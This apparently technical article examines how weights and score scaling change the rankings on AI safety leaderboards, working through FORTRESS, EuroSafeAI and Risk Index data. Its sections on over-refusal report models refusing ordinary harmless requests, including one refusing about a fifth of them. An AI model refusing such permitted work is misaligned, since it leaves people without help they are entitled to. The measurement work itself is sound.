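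According to Wainer, the theorem requires that there be sufficiently many variables, that a higher score be better on every variable, and that the variables correlate positively with one another. Safety tests do not always correlate positively, even when a higher score is better on all of them. For example, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports an average correlation of -0.42 between tests of refusing harmful requests and tests of over-refusal.

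The agreement formula shows how much depends on positive correlation. Keep c at 0.5 and add tests:

| Number of tests | r if tests correlate at 0.3 | Pairs in opposite order | r if tests are uncorrelated | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.963 | 8.7% | 0.894 | 14.8% |
| 20 | 0.987 | 5.1% | 0.894 | 14.8% |
| 80 | 0.996 | 2.7% | 0.894 | 14.8% |

When tests are uncorrelated, r is 1/√(1 + c²) regardless of the number of tests, k. When tests are positively correlated, r approaches 1 as k grows. The gap between r and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but the share of swapped pairs shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. Halving the share of swapped pairs therefore takes about four times as many tests, and few safety leaderboards have even 20.

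Keeping c fixed also means that no test keeps a large share of the weight as others are added. If one test always counts for 40 percent and the rest divide the remainder equally, agreement with equal weights gets worse as the number of tests grows. For tests that correlate at 0.3, r falls from 0.96 with five tests towards 0.85 with very many, because the favoured test's share of the equal-weight composite keeps shrinking.

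Newman read the theorem more generously. He considered weights that follow the order of importance, so that with ten attributes the most important gets a weight of 10, the next 9, and the last 1. He found that even when the attributes are uncorrelated, the squared correlation between scores with these weights and scores with equal weights stays at about 0.79 or higher for up to ten attributes. He concluded that any positive weights are as good as any others when no correlations are negative. But a squared correlation of 0.79 is a correlation of 0.89, which means that about 15 percent of pairs are in opposite order under the two weightings. This may be close enough for a psychologist who wants a rough measure of merit, but probably not for a company that advertises its place on a leaderboard.

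### Tests that come in clusters

Correlations vary across pairs of real tests. Some tests form clusters, correlating strongly within a cluster and weakly between clusters. The average correlation can then be misleading, because the effect of a new weighting depends on whether it moves weight within a cluster or between clusters.

Suppose a leaderboard has two jailbreak tests that correlate at 0.8 and two honesty tests that also correlate at 0.8, while the jailbreak tests have no correlation with the honesty tests. Someone replaces the equal weights of 0.25 with two weights of 0.375 and two of 0.125, so c is 0.5. There are two natural ways to hand out these weights:

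| | Jailbreak tests | Honesty tests | r with equal weights | Pairs out of 190 in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour one test in each cluster | 0.375 and 0.125 | 0.375 and 0.125 | 0.986 | 10 |
| Favour one cluster | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0.894 | 28 |

The same four weights produce almost three times as many swaps when they favour a whole cluster. If the organisers put the average correlation of 0.27 into the simple formula, they would get an r of 0.953 and expect about 19 swaps, which is wrong in both cases.

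Adding tests does not solve this problem. If each cluster had 50 tests instead of two, moving from an even split to 75 percent on jailbreaks and 25 percent on honesty would still give an r of 0.894. The leaderboard would appear to meet Wilks's requirement for many tests, but changing the weights would affect it as if it had only two uncorrelated tests.

Rozeboom worked out a general formula for the squared correlation between scores with randomly chosen weights and scores with equal weights. On average, it is close to 1/(1 + c²(1 - α)). Here α is coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of tests measures one thing. It rises with both the number of tests and their average correlation. Twenty tests that correlate at 0.2 on average have an α of 0.83, so even fairly uneven weights, with a c² of 0.5, give a squared correlation above 0.92 on average.

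Rozeboom's worst case depends instead on principal components. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the tests that captures the most variation between models, and the second captures the most of what remains. If all the tests point the same way, the squared correlation can fall to about 1/(1 + c²R), where R is the second component's variance divided by the first's. He notes that R can be 0.5 or more even when there are many tests and 1 - α is small. With c at 0.5, 1 - α at 0.1 and R at 0.5, a typical reweighting gives an r of 0.99 and reverses 5 percent of pairs, while the worst one gives 0.94 and reverses 11 percent. The worst case matters because people rarely choose weights at random. A person who thinks honesty matters more than jailbreaks will raise the weight of every honesty test, and that kind of change comes closest to the worst case.

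*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three clusters among eight safety benchmarks given to 134 models. The factor behind the largest cluster, how strictly a model refuses, has a correlation of 0.01 with the factor behind TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and 0.65 with the factor behind AdvBench and Health-ORSC. Suppose the cluster averages correlated like these factors, and a leaderboard changed the weights on two clusters from 50/50 to 75/25. The old and new combined scores would correlate at 0.90 for the strictness and TruthfulQA clusters, and at 0.97 for the strictness and AdvBench clusters. The choice of weights is therefore more worth arguing about when the clusters are weakly correlated.

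### Why leading models are the hard case

Most people who consult a leaderboard want to know which of the best few models to use. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies Wilks's theorem to this kind of choice, in which someone takes the highest scorers first, and concludes that weights are unimportant because the rank order stays almost constant. The trouble is that a nearly constant order across the whole list can conceal a complete reversal at the top. The following eight models are invented:

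| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Composite, 60% on test 1 | Composite, 40% on test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90 | 75 | 84 | 81 |
| E | 85 | 80 | 83 | 82 |
| F | 80 | 85 | 82 | 83 |
| G | 75 | 90 | 81 | 84 |
| H | 60 | 55 | 58 | 57 |
| I | 45 | 50 | 47 | 48 |
| J | 35 | 30 | 33 | 32 |
| K | 20 | 25 | 22 | 23 |

Across all eight models, the two tests correlate at 0.93 and the two composites at 0.997, but these correlations are high only because of the weak models. The top four models appear in exactly reversed order, and among them the tests correlate at -1.

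Selecting models with high average scores lowers the correlation between tests, even when the tests have no built-in conflict. Each test score is the model's own average plus a deviation from that average. Selection narrows the spread of the averages but leaves the deviations unchanged. A model's deviations always sum to zero, so they correlate negatively with one another, at -1/(k - 1) when the k tests are alike. The narrower the spread of the averages, the more the deviations determine the correlation between tests.

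The effect is large, as the next table shows for five tests with normally distributed scores. The best models are those with the highest unweighted average. The agreement columns compare equal weights with a weight of 0.40 on one test and 0.15 on each of the other four.

| Models compared | Correlation between tests, starting at 0.6 | Agreement (r) | Correlation between tests, starting at 0.3 | Agreement (r) |
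|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Top half | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Top fifth | 0.15 | 0.94 | -0.07 | 0.86 |
| Top tenth | 0.08 | 0.92 | -0.10 | 0.82 |

Tests that are strongly correlated across all models are nearly uncorrelated among the top tenth, and tests that are only moderately correlated become slightly negatively correlated there. The arccos rule underestimates the number of swaps among the selected models because many of them score just above the cut-off and close to one another.

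McClelland reached a similar conclusion from the logic of choice. He argues that anyone picking a single option can ignore the dominated ones. With two attributes, the remaining options must be in opposite orders on the two, because an option ahead on both would dominate the other. He gives an example from his own field, graduate admissions. Test scores and college grades correlate positively among applicants, but applicants with high marks on both, or low marks on both, are easy to decide on. The hard decisions are between people who are strong on one and weak on the other.

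To see how negative the correlations get, he placed undominated options along curves of the form x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1. When a is 1, the curve is a straight line, and each gain on one attribute means an equal loss on the other. The trade-off becomes milder as a increases. The correlation is -1 when a is 1, -0.93 when a is 2, and still -0.73 when a is 8. He stopped at 8 because one option on that curve scores 0.92 on both attributes, which leaves little to decide. Correlations in real cases fell in the same range, with -0.98 between stopping power and avoidance of injury for the Denver bullets, and -0.87 between quality and low cost for eight undominated cars.

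With more attributes, a gain on one can be offset by small losses on several others, so the correlations are weaker. In his simulations, the average correlation for almost every curve was close to the floor, which is -1/(k - 1) for k attributes. He also found this in a Massachusetts school board's six proposals for dividing a fixed budget among four subjects. Individual correlations ran from -0.96 to 0.73, but they averaged -0.33, which is the floor for four attributes. For eight attributes the floor is only -0.14, but an average correlation at that level still means that the plain average of the attributes hardly distinguishes the options.

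His argument applies less well to a leaderboard with many tests, because a model needs only one unusually good result to be undominated. In the six-test Risk Index standings of May 2026, only two of the eight flagship models were dominated, and some of the other six were far from the top. For such leaderboards, selecting models by overall score finds the realistic candidates better than removing the dominated ones does.

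### How much a wrong order costs

A low correlation between two weightings does not by itself mean that a chooser loses much. McClelland's curve with a = 2, a quarter circle, illustrates this. If someone's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only 12 percent of the variance in that person's evaluations of the options on the curve. If the true weight on the more important attribute is above 0.58, ignoring the other attribute gives a higher correlation than weighting the two equally.

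But the person only needs one option. The best option scores 0.95 and 0.32 and is worth 0.79 by the true weights. With equal weights, the person would choose the option that scores 0.71 on both attributes, which is worth 0.71, or 90 percent of the best. With the weights reversed, they would choose the option that scores 0.32 and 0.95, which is worth about 60 percent of the best. By this measure, equal weights are better than using only one attribute until that attribute's true weight passes 0.71.

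The loss depends on the shape of the trade-off. When a is 8, equal weights always achieve at least 91.7 percent of the best possible value. When a is 1.1, the trade-off is close to a straight line, and equal weights lose 11 percent if the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and up to 47 percent if they are more extreme. McClelland found that putting the weights in the right order avoids most of the loss. On the quarter circle, if an attribute's true weight is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 achieves at least 95 percent of the best possible value. A hospital that is sure honesty matters more than jailbreak resistance can therefore do fairly well without deciding whether it matters two or three times as much.

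Newman's comparison of 24 cars, which McClelland reported, shows how weights affect rankings when correlations are mixed. The automobile club had excluded vehicles below its minimum standards, and among the rest, cars with better fuel economy tended to do worse on acceleration, quietness and crashworthiness. Newman ranked the cars under four weightings: the club's own, an exaggerated version of it, equal weights, and weights based on order of importance. Kendall's tau between pairs of rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.85. The BMW 530i came first under equal weights, narrowly ahead of the Volvo 164E, but tied for eighth under the club's weights and came fourteenth under the exaggerated ones. The Volvo came first under all three unequal weightings, so a buyer could have relied on its rank much more than on the BMW's.

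### Evidence from AI benchmarks

AI researchers have found the same weakening of correlations, mostly on tests of capability. *BenchScope* (2026) compared MATH, a set of competition math problems, with MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Across models of widely varying size, scores on the two tests correlate at about 0.5, because larger models tend to do better on both. Among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation is -0.68. A developer choosing a model that fits on a particular machine is comparing models of similar size.

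*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) found that 12 benchmarks effectively measure 2.1 separate dimensions across 295 models, but 4.8 across the 148 at the frontier. Tests that look nearly interchangeable across all the models therefore provide much more separate information about the strong ones, so the choice of weights can affect the rankings of strong models more.

Test scores can correlate strongly even among strong models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 across 34 frontier models between SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Leaving out the models that scored below 40 on SWE-bench only lowered it to 0.69. But this removed just two models, and most of the rest were still spread between 42 and 81, so the result is weak evidence about the top five. The paper notes that the relationship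 shows up only across a wide range of scores.

A test can also stop distinguishing between models. In *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), one set of questions, selected because they separated models well, gave every model the same score once the weak ones were removed. When the leading models all score the same on a test, it has no correlation with the other tests among those models, and changing its weight cannot reorder them as long as the other tests keep the same weights relative to each other.

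Anyone applying the agreement formula to leading models should therefore measure the correlations between tests across those models, but there are few leading models to measure. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero with fifteen models. A measured correlation of -0.2 is thus compatible with a true value of 0.2, and for five tests the formula gives an r of 0.63 for -0.2 and 0.95 for 0.2. With a short list of models, recomputing the ranking under several plausible sets of weights is more informative than putting an estimated correlation into the formula.

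## Why a test's real influence differs from its stated weight

Real scores vary far more on some tests than on others, unlike in most of the previous section's examples, where every test had the same spread. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), frontier models score between 50 and 80 percent on GPQA's science questions and between 40 and 99 percent on HumanEval, a coding test. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, leading models all score close to a ceiling of about 95 percent. If each test had a third of the weight, two models' averages could differ by almost 20 points because of HumanEval, by 10 because of GPQA, and by hardly anything because of HellaSwag.

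### Splitting the spread of an average

The following four models and two tests are invented, and each test has a stated weight of one half.

| Model | Resisting jailbreaks | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| M | 70 | 96 | 83 |
| N | 50 | 84 | 67 |
| P | 30 | 92 | 61 |

The average ranks the models in the same order as the jailbreak test. The honesty test has no visible effect on that order, even though P comes second on honesty and L third.

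To measure each test's influence, start from the variance of the composite, C. Because C is a weighted sum of test scores, its variance splits into one term per test:

var(C) = w₁ cov(x₁, C) + w₂ cov(x₂, C) + ...

Dividing each term by the total gives the test's effective weight:

effective weight of test i = wᵢ × cov(xᵢ, C) / var(C)

Effective weights sum to one, as stated weights do. In the table, the jailbreak scores have a variance of 666.7 and the honesty scores 26.7, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Because each test has a stated weight of one half, its covariance with the average is half its own variance, and multiplying by the weight halves it again. Jailbreaks therefore contribute 166.7 to the variance of the average and honesty contributes 6.7. Dividing each by the total gives effective weights of 96 percent for jailbreaks and 4 percent for honesty.

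For uncorrelated tests to have equal influence, their weights must be inversely proportional to their standard deviations. Honesty has a standard deviation of 5.2 here, compared with 25.8 for the other test, so it would need five sixths of the stated weight. When tests correlate, cov(xᵢ, C) also includes the covariance of test i with every other test, so a test has more influence if its scores correlate positively with the others.

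A fully saturated test, on which every model gets the same score, has an effective weight of zero whatever its stated weight.

The same calculation works on the Risk Index standings of May 2026, using the seven models with results on all six tests:

| Test | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 16.7% | 29.6% |
| Agent Red Teaming | 16.7% | 23.4% |
| Miscalibration | 16.7% | 22.4% |
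| MASK | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Machiavelli | 16.7% | 4.3% |
| TextQuests Harm | 16.7% | 1.3% |

The two tests set in text games, Machiavelli and TextQuests, make up a third of the stated weight but account for less than 6 percent of the differences between models. This helps to explain why merging them into one component left the order unchanged. Six of the seven models score between 52 and 57 on Machiavelli, so it barely separates them. TextQuests scores vary more, but they are only weakly related to a model's overall result.

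### An index whose top five share a perfect score

EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) ranks 17 models by their respect for human rights and democracy. On its *AI Safety Research* page, EuroSafeAI describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation led by Zhijing Jin. It says the index gives equal weight to each of its four dimensions. The data were last updated in the first quarter of 2026, and EuroSafeAI calls them preliminary.

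| Place | Model | Human rights | Resisting sociopolitical harm | Opposing authoritarianism | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 100 | 68 | 81 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 71 | 100 | 66 | 79 |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 | 59 | 100 | 68 | 76 |
| 4 | GPT-5.4 | 60 | 100 | 64 | 75 |
| 5 | GPT-5.4 Mini | 57 | 100 | 64 | 74 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 96 | 71 | 73 |
| 16 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 50 | 78 | 67 | 65 |
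| 17 | Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | 50 | 68 | 63 | 60 |

The ranking has only three columns of scores. For all 17 models, the overall score equals the mean of those three, so each has a weight of one third, not the quarter that the description implies. The fourth dimension, resistance to historical revisionism, has no weight in the ranking. EuroSafeAI gives its score as "undefined", with a grade of D, on the certificates for DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On an older copy of the site, the certificates had scores of 92.15 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0 for GLM 5, though the 0 may just mean that the result was missing.

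Among the top five models, resistance to sociopolitical harm adds the same 33.3 points to every score, so its effective weight is zero. Human rights scores range from 57 to 74 and have an effective weight of 85 percent. Opposition to authoritarianism accounts for the other 15 percent. The models rank in the same order on human rights as they do overall, except that GPT-5.5 places above GPT-5.4 overall. It trails GPT-5.4 by one point on human rights but ranks higher because it leads by four on opposition to authoritarianism.

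Across all 17 models, however, sociopolitical harm has the largest effective weight, at 52 percent, followed by human rights at 41 percent and authoritarianism at 7 percent. The sociopolitical harm test cannot separate the leaders from each other, but it does more than any other test to separate them from the rest. Someone choosing between the two Claude models and someone screening out weak models therefore read the same column but are in effect using different indexes.

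### Raw scores, min-max, standard scores and ranks

Normalisation changes effective weights because it changes the spread of each test. Min-max scaling sets the lowest score on each test to 0 and the highest to 1, with the others in proportion:

scaled score = (score - lowest) / (highest - lowest)

Standard scores, as described earlier, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Ranking keeps only each model's place on each test. For models L to P, the four methods give these averages:

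| Model | Raw scores | Min-max | Standard scores | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 89 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 2 |
| M | 83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| N | 67 | 0.17 | -0.77 | 3.5 |
| P | 61 | 0.33 | -0.39 | 3 |

Every method except the raw average ranks M above L and P above N. Those three methods all increase the influence of honesty, whose original scores span only 12 points.

Now suppose the leaderboard adds a fifth model, Q, which scores 60 on jailbreaks and only 36 on honesty. The raw averages of the other four stay the same, but the other columns change:

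| Model | Min-max | Standard scores | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.93 | 0.85 | 2 |
| M | 0.83 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| N | 0.57 | -0.13 | 4 |
| P | 0.47 | -0.41 | 3.5 |
| Q | 0.25 | -0.88 | 4 |

Adding Q makes L overtake M and N overtake P under min-max scaling, although those four models' scores haven't changed. Q stretches the honesty range from 12 points to 60, so each point of honesty counts for a fifth as much as before, and M's eight-point lead in honesty no longer outweighs L's 20-point lead on jailbreaks. Removing Q would reverse both pairs again. Standard scores produce the same reversals because one distant model also inflates the standard deviation. Converting scores to ranks keeps the original order here, but adding a model can still reorder others under ranking, as it can under some voting rules.

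Some AI leaderboards use min-max scaling. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, applies it separately to each competition and budget, giving the best model in the comparison a 1 and the worst a 0. A competition in which the models' raw scores are nearly equal can then separate them as much as one in which the best model wins by a wide margin.

Converting scores to ranks avoids the problem of outliers by discarding the size of the gaps between scores. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008), a guide to country rankings, gives an example using average years of schooling in 23 countries. Japan, with 9.5 years, ranks three places above the Netherlands, with 9.4, while South Korea ranks only one place above Germany despite leading by 0.6 years. On a nearly saturated safety test, ranking would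 similarly magnify differences of a fraction of a point.

Another remedy is to limit the outliers. The OECD handbook describes an environmental index that sets the highest 2.5 percent and lowest 2.5 percent of values to the cut-off at each end. This method suits a table of 150 countries better than a leaderboard of 17 models, where 2.5 percent is less than one model.

Standardising the EuroSafeAI scores brings the effective weights close to equal, at 33 percent for human rights, 37 for sociopolitical harm and 30 for authoritarianism. It also moves Gemini 3.1 Pro from eighth to fourth and GPT-5.4 from fourth to seventh, judging by the rounded scores. But a point on authoritarianism then counts as much as three points on human rights. The authoritarianism scores range only from 62 to 71, and if much of that spread is measurement error, standardising mostly amplifies the error.

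Publishing one ranking that combines scores and another that combines ranks at least shows whether that choice matters. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) reports both. The new Italian model it tested placed above four other Italian models and below GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B in each, so the choice between scores and ranks cannot explain that result.

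### When unequal influence is a fault

Unequal influence is not always a mistake. The OECD handbook says that weights in a weighted average are trade-offs, not measures of importance. Equal weights on two tests mean that a point gained on one makes up for a point lost on the other. If a point of jailbreak resistance is worth a point of honesty, L should rank above M, because it is 20 points better on one test and only eight points worse on the other. The handbook adds that normalising can make things less clear when all the indicators are already percentages of the same thing.

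Safety scores reported as percentages often measure different things, as attack success and miscalibration do on the Risk Index. When such scores are averaged without rescaling, the trade-off between them depends on how the test designers happened to build their scales. Equal weights therefore do not make the tests equally important in the result.

### How researchers measure importance in country rankings

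Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and none of them correlate, publications account for 7/9 of the variance in the index, or 78 percent. (The paper gives the other two 1.6 percent each, but its own formula gives 1/9, or 11 percent, which brings the total to 100.)

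Standardising equalises the variances, but correlated measures can still have more influence than their stated weights. Suppose the three measures have equal stated weights and a variance of 1, and teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 but neither correlates with publications. Publications then has an effective weight of 23 percent, and the other two have 39 percent each. The same double counting occurs in AI benchmarks. *BenchScope* reports a correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two tests of reasoning and knowledge. The OECD handbook warns against automatically reducing weights in such cases, because two correlated indicators may still measure different things that both matter.

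Paruolo and colleagues credit effective weights to work on psychological tests in the late 1960s. They object that an effective weight can be negative, so it is not a true share of the variance, and that it captures only straight-line relationships. They prefer the main effect, which is the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold a component fixed. When the relationship between the component and the composite is a straight line, the main effect equals their squared correlation.

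Main effects and effective weights can give quite different pictures of how much each test matters. In the dean's second case, the main effects are 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for teaching, a ratio of almost three to one, while the effective weights differ by a factor of 1.7. A test with a stated weight of zero also has an effective weight of zero, but if it correlates at 0.9 with the composite, its main effect is 0.81. A large main effect therefore shows that a test agrees with the ranking, but not that it drives the ranking.

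Paruolo and colleagues studied six indices, and Becker, Saisana and colleagues studied three more in *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017). The table below gives some of the gaps they found, with the main effects in each index rescaled to sum to one.

| Index | Component | Stated weight | Share of main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Enrolment in education | 0.11 | 0.25 |
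| Times Higher Education ranking, 2008 | Teacher-student ratio | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Resource Governance Index | Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Good Country Index | Peace and security | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Good Country Index | Culture | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Water Retention Index | Slope of the land | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Water Retention Index | Groundwater | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy had three times the stated weight of school enrolment, but their main effects on the index were nearly the same. The four components correlated at 0.70 to 0.81, so they ranked countries similarly. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Good Country Index, the peace and security component had almost no influence because it correlated negatively with the other six.

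Changing the stated weights often cannot close these gaps. Paruolo and colleagues studied five indices, looking for weights that would give each component its stated importance, and four of the indices required negative weights. For the Resource Governance Index, Becker and colleagues needed a weight of 1.30 on reporting practices and -0.46 on safeguards and quality controls. A negative weight on a safety test would reward a model for doing worse, so no leaderboard could use such weights. The Water Retention Index was easier to correct because its components were weakly correlated. Weights between 0.10 and 0.29 gave all five components equal main effects.

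Even corrections that keep weights positive can change a ranking greatly. When Becker and colleagues reweighted the Good Country Index to make its main effects more equal, Sudan rose 86 places out of 125 and Ireland fell from first to below twentieth. They advise against adopting such weights blindly and use the results mainly to find components that add little or conflict with the others.

### Why new models change the effective weights

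Variances and covariances describe a particular set of models, so effective weights change when the set does, even if the formula stays the same. The two lowest models in the EuroSafeAI table show how large the change can be:

| Models included | Human rights | Sociopolitical harm | Authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| All 17 | 41% | 52% | 7% |

Adding the last two models makes sociopolitical harm, rather than human rights, the most influential dimension. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so models far from the rest add much more to it. These two models, which scored 78 and 68 against a mean of 93, account for about 70 percent of the variance on that test.

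A test's influence also changes as models improve. On a test scored from 0 to 100, the spread is greatest when about half the models score near 0 and the rest near 100. The virology test has the largest effective weight on the Risk Index partly because two flagship models score in the low 40s and most of the others score nearly 100. If more developers train their models to refuse such questions, the spread will eventually shrink and the test will lose influence, even if its stated weight stays the same.

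With raw scores, a new entry cannot reorder the older models because it does not change their averages. With min-max or standard scores, it can reorder them if the publisher recalculates the scores for every new entry. To prevent this, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales each result between two fixed reference scores and keeps values below 0 or above 1. The report raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared, and it cautions that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same set of references.

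## When safety tests pull against each other

Many safety leaderboards include a pair of tests whose scores are likely to correlate negatively, and weights affect rankings most when they do. A model that refuses more requests usually scores better on a test of harmful requests and worse on a test of harmless ones.

Suppose a model rates the danger of each request and refuses any request rated above a cut-off. The ratings of harmless requests are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of harmful requests have the same spread around a mean of 2. With a cut-off of 1, the model refuses 84 percent of harmful requests and 16 percent of harmless ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0 raises these figures to 98 and 50 percent. But if further training helps the model tell the two kinds apart, moving the harmful mean to 3, the model can use a cut-off of 1.5 and refuse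 93 percent of harmful requests and only 7 percent of harmless ones. Scores for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones are therefore negatively correlated among models that differ mainly in their cut-offs, but positively correlated among models that differ mainly in how well they tell the requests apart.

### Tests of needless refusal

The standard example of over-refusal is a chatbot that won't explain how to "kill" a Python thread, which is an ordinary programming task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a test of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests like this with unsafe ones that look similar. People wrote its prompts by hand, while OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, generates prompts automatically to produce more.

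In the HELM Safety leaderboard that Kaiyom and colleagues built, over-refusal has less than a fifth of the weight, because only XSTest covers it and some XSTest prompts are unsafe. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the three tests of harmful requests. HELM Safety also no longer shows much of the conflict between caution and usefulness. The Stanford AIMS Lab marks XSTest as saturated, and its *HarmBench* describes one of the harmful-request tests the same way.

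Separate tests of harmful and harmless prompts also often cover different subjects. If the harmful prompts were about explosives and the harmless ones about fraud, a model could refuse every question about explosives, answer every question about fraud, and still look well balanced. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by pairing each of its 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same subject. One harmful prompt asks for an account of a 1950 robbery in Boston, updated so that the robbers defeat modern security systems. The harmless version asks only for an account of the original robbery.

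The prompts cover three domains: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), political violence and terrorism, and crime. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply names specific ingredients for an explosive. Three AI models answer the questions by majority vote, and the share of yes answers is the reply's harm score. A model's risk score is the average of its harm scores. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses. Lower is better on both.

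### Six winners from one pair of scores

Knight and colleagues tested 26 models. Developers have since replaced most of them, so the results are better evidence about how weights affect rankings than about which model to buy today. Across all 26, the risk and over-refusal scores correlate at -0.58. Excluding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two older Anthropic models that refused far more harmless prompts than the rest, strengthens the correlation to -0.69.

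DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score, at 78.05, and the lowest over-refusal score. The paper's abstract gives the latter as 0.06, but that must be a misprint, because 0.06 percent of 500 prompts is less than one prompt. The tables give 0.60, which is three prompts. OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 on risk and 5.20 on over-refusal. If w is the weight on risk, the two models tie when

21.69w + 5.20(1 - w) = 78.05w + 0.60(1 - w)

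The solution is the switching weight, the weight at which two models change places. It equals the gap in over-refusal divided by the sum of the two gaps:

w = 4.60 / (4.60 + 56.36) = 0.075

So o1 ranks ahead of R1 once risk carries more than 7.5 percent of the weight. (With the misprinted score, the threshold would be 8.4 percent.) Hardly anyone would give risk less than that, so the choice of weights is unlikely to change the order of these two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, but it refused 21.80 percent of harmless prompts. It ranks ahead of o1 only when risk carries more than 69 percent of the weight, which a cautious organisation might well choose.

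The table below shows the only six models that can rank first overall under some weighting. o1 is not among them. The last column repeats the calculation with scores from Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts to the public ones for a total of more than 1,000 harmful prompts. "Thinking" versions reason at length before they answer.

| Winner | Risk, public prompts | Over-refusal, public prompts | Wins when risk has this weight, public prompts | Same, larger set |
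|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.60 | Below 1.9% | Below 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.20 | 1.9% to 2.4% | 1.9% to 4% |
| Claude 4 Opus Thinking | 26.45 | 1.70 | 2.4% to 25% | 4% to 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 19.57 | 4.00 | 25% to 62% | 33% to 52% |
| o3 | 17.20 | 7.80 | 62% to 82% | 52% to 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.80 | Above 82% | Above 82% |

The first two rows hardly matter, because they require unrealistic weights and depend on a handful of refused prompts. The other four rows cover almost the whole range. On the larger set, equal weighting puts Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking ahead of o3 by less than a tenth of a point, and moving two percentage points of weight towards risk reverses their order.

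Scale AI publishes both risk and over-refusal scores but ranks models by risk alone, which gives risk a weight of 100 percent. Under that rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet shares third place among more than fifty models, even though it refuses about one harmless prompt in five. Claude Opus 4.6, run without extended thinking, shares 22nd place. A bank choosing an assistant for its fraud investigators would learn more from the over-refusal scores in the next column than from the ranks.

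The trade-off also varies by subject. On the weapons prompts, Claude 4 Opus Thinking had a risk score of 14.74 and refused about one harmless prompt. It ranks first for any weight on risk between 1 and 88 percent, so people with very different priorities could agree on it. On the crime prompts, its risk score was 39.38, and o3 ranks first for any weight on risk between 20 and 87 percent. The choice between these two models depends more on the weight given to each subject than on the weight given to refusals. You can't see this in the combined scores, which average over subjects where the models have quite different strengths.

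### What an equal weight means here

Risk dominates a 50/50 average of the two raw FORTRESS scores, which have different units and very different spreads. Risk is the share of yes answers and has a standard deviation of 18.0 across the 26 models. Over-refusal is the share of refused prompts and has a standard deviation of 4.4. As a result, risk has an effective weight of 111 percent in the average, and over-refusal has an effective weight of -11 percent. The negative weight means that models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to get better averages, because they gain more on risk than they lose on over-refusal.

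Standardising the scores makes one point of over-refusal count as much as four points of risk. Weighting the two standardised scores equally is then the same as giving the raw risk score a weight of only 20 percent, and the winner changes from Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking to Claude 4 Opus Thinking. The risk weight at which o1 passes R1 rises from 7.5 to 25 percent. Readers therefore can't interpret a statement such as "safety counts for 60 percent" unless the publisher also says how it scaled the scores.

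Standardising the scores doesn't remove the conflict between tests. If the scores were normally distributed, the agreement formula implies that changing the weights on two standardised tests from 60/40 to 40/60 would reverse the order of about 24 percent of model pairs at a correlation of -0.58, compared with about 7 percent at +0.58.

### An index that favours refusal

Artificial Analysis builds this trade-off into its safety index. The score rises with both the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones. It draws on four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. The company counts compliance because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. It gives refusal more weight because of the kind of harm the index covers.

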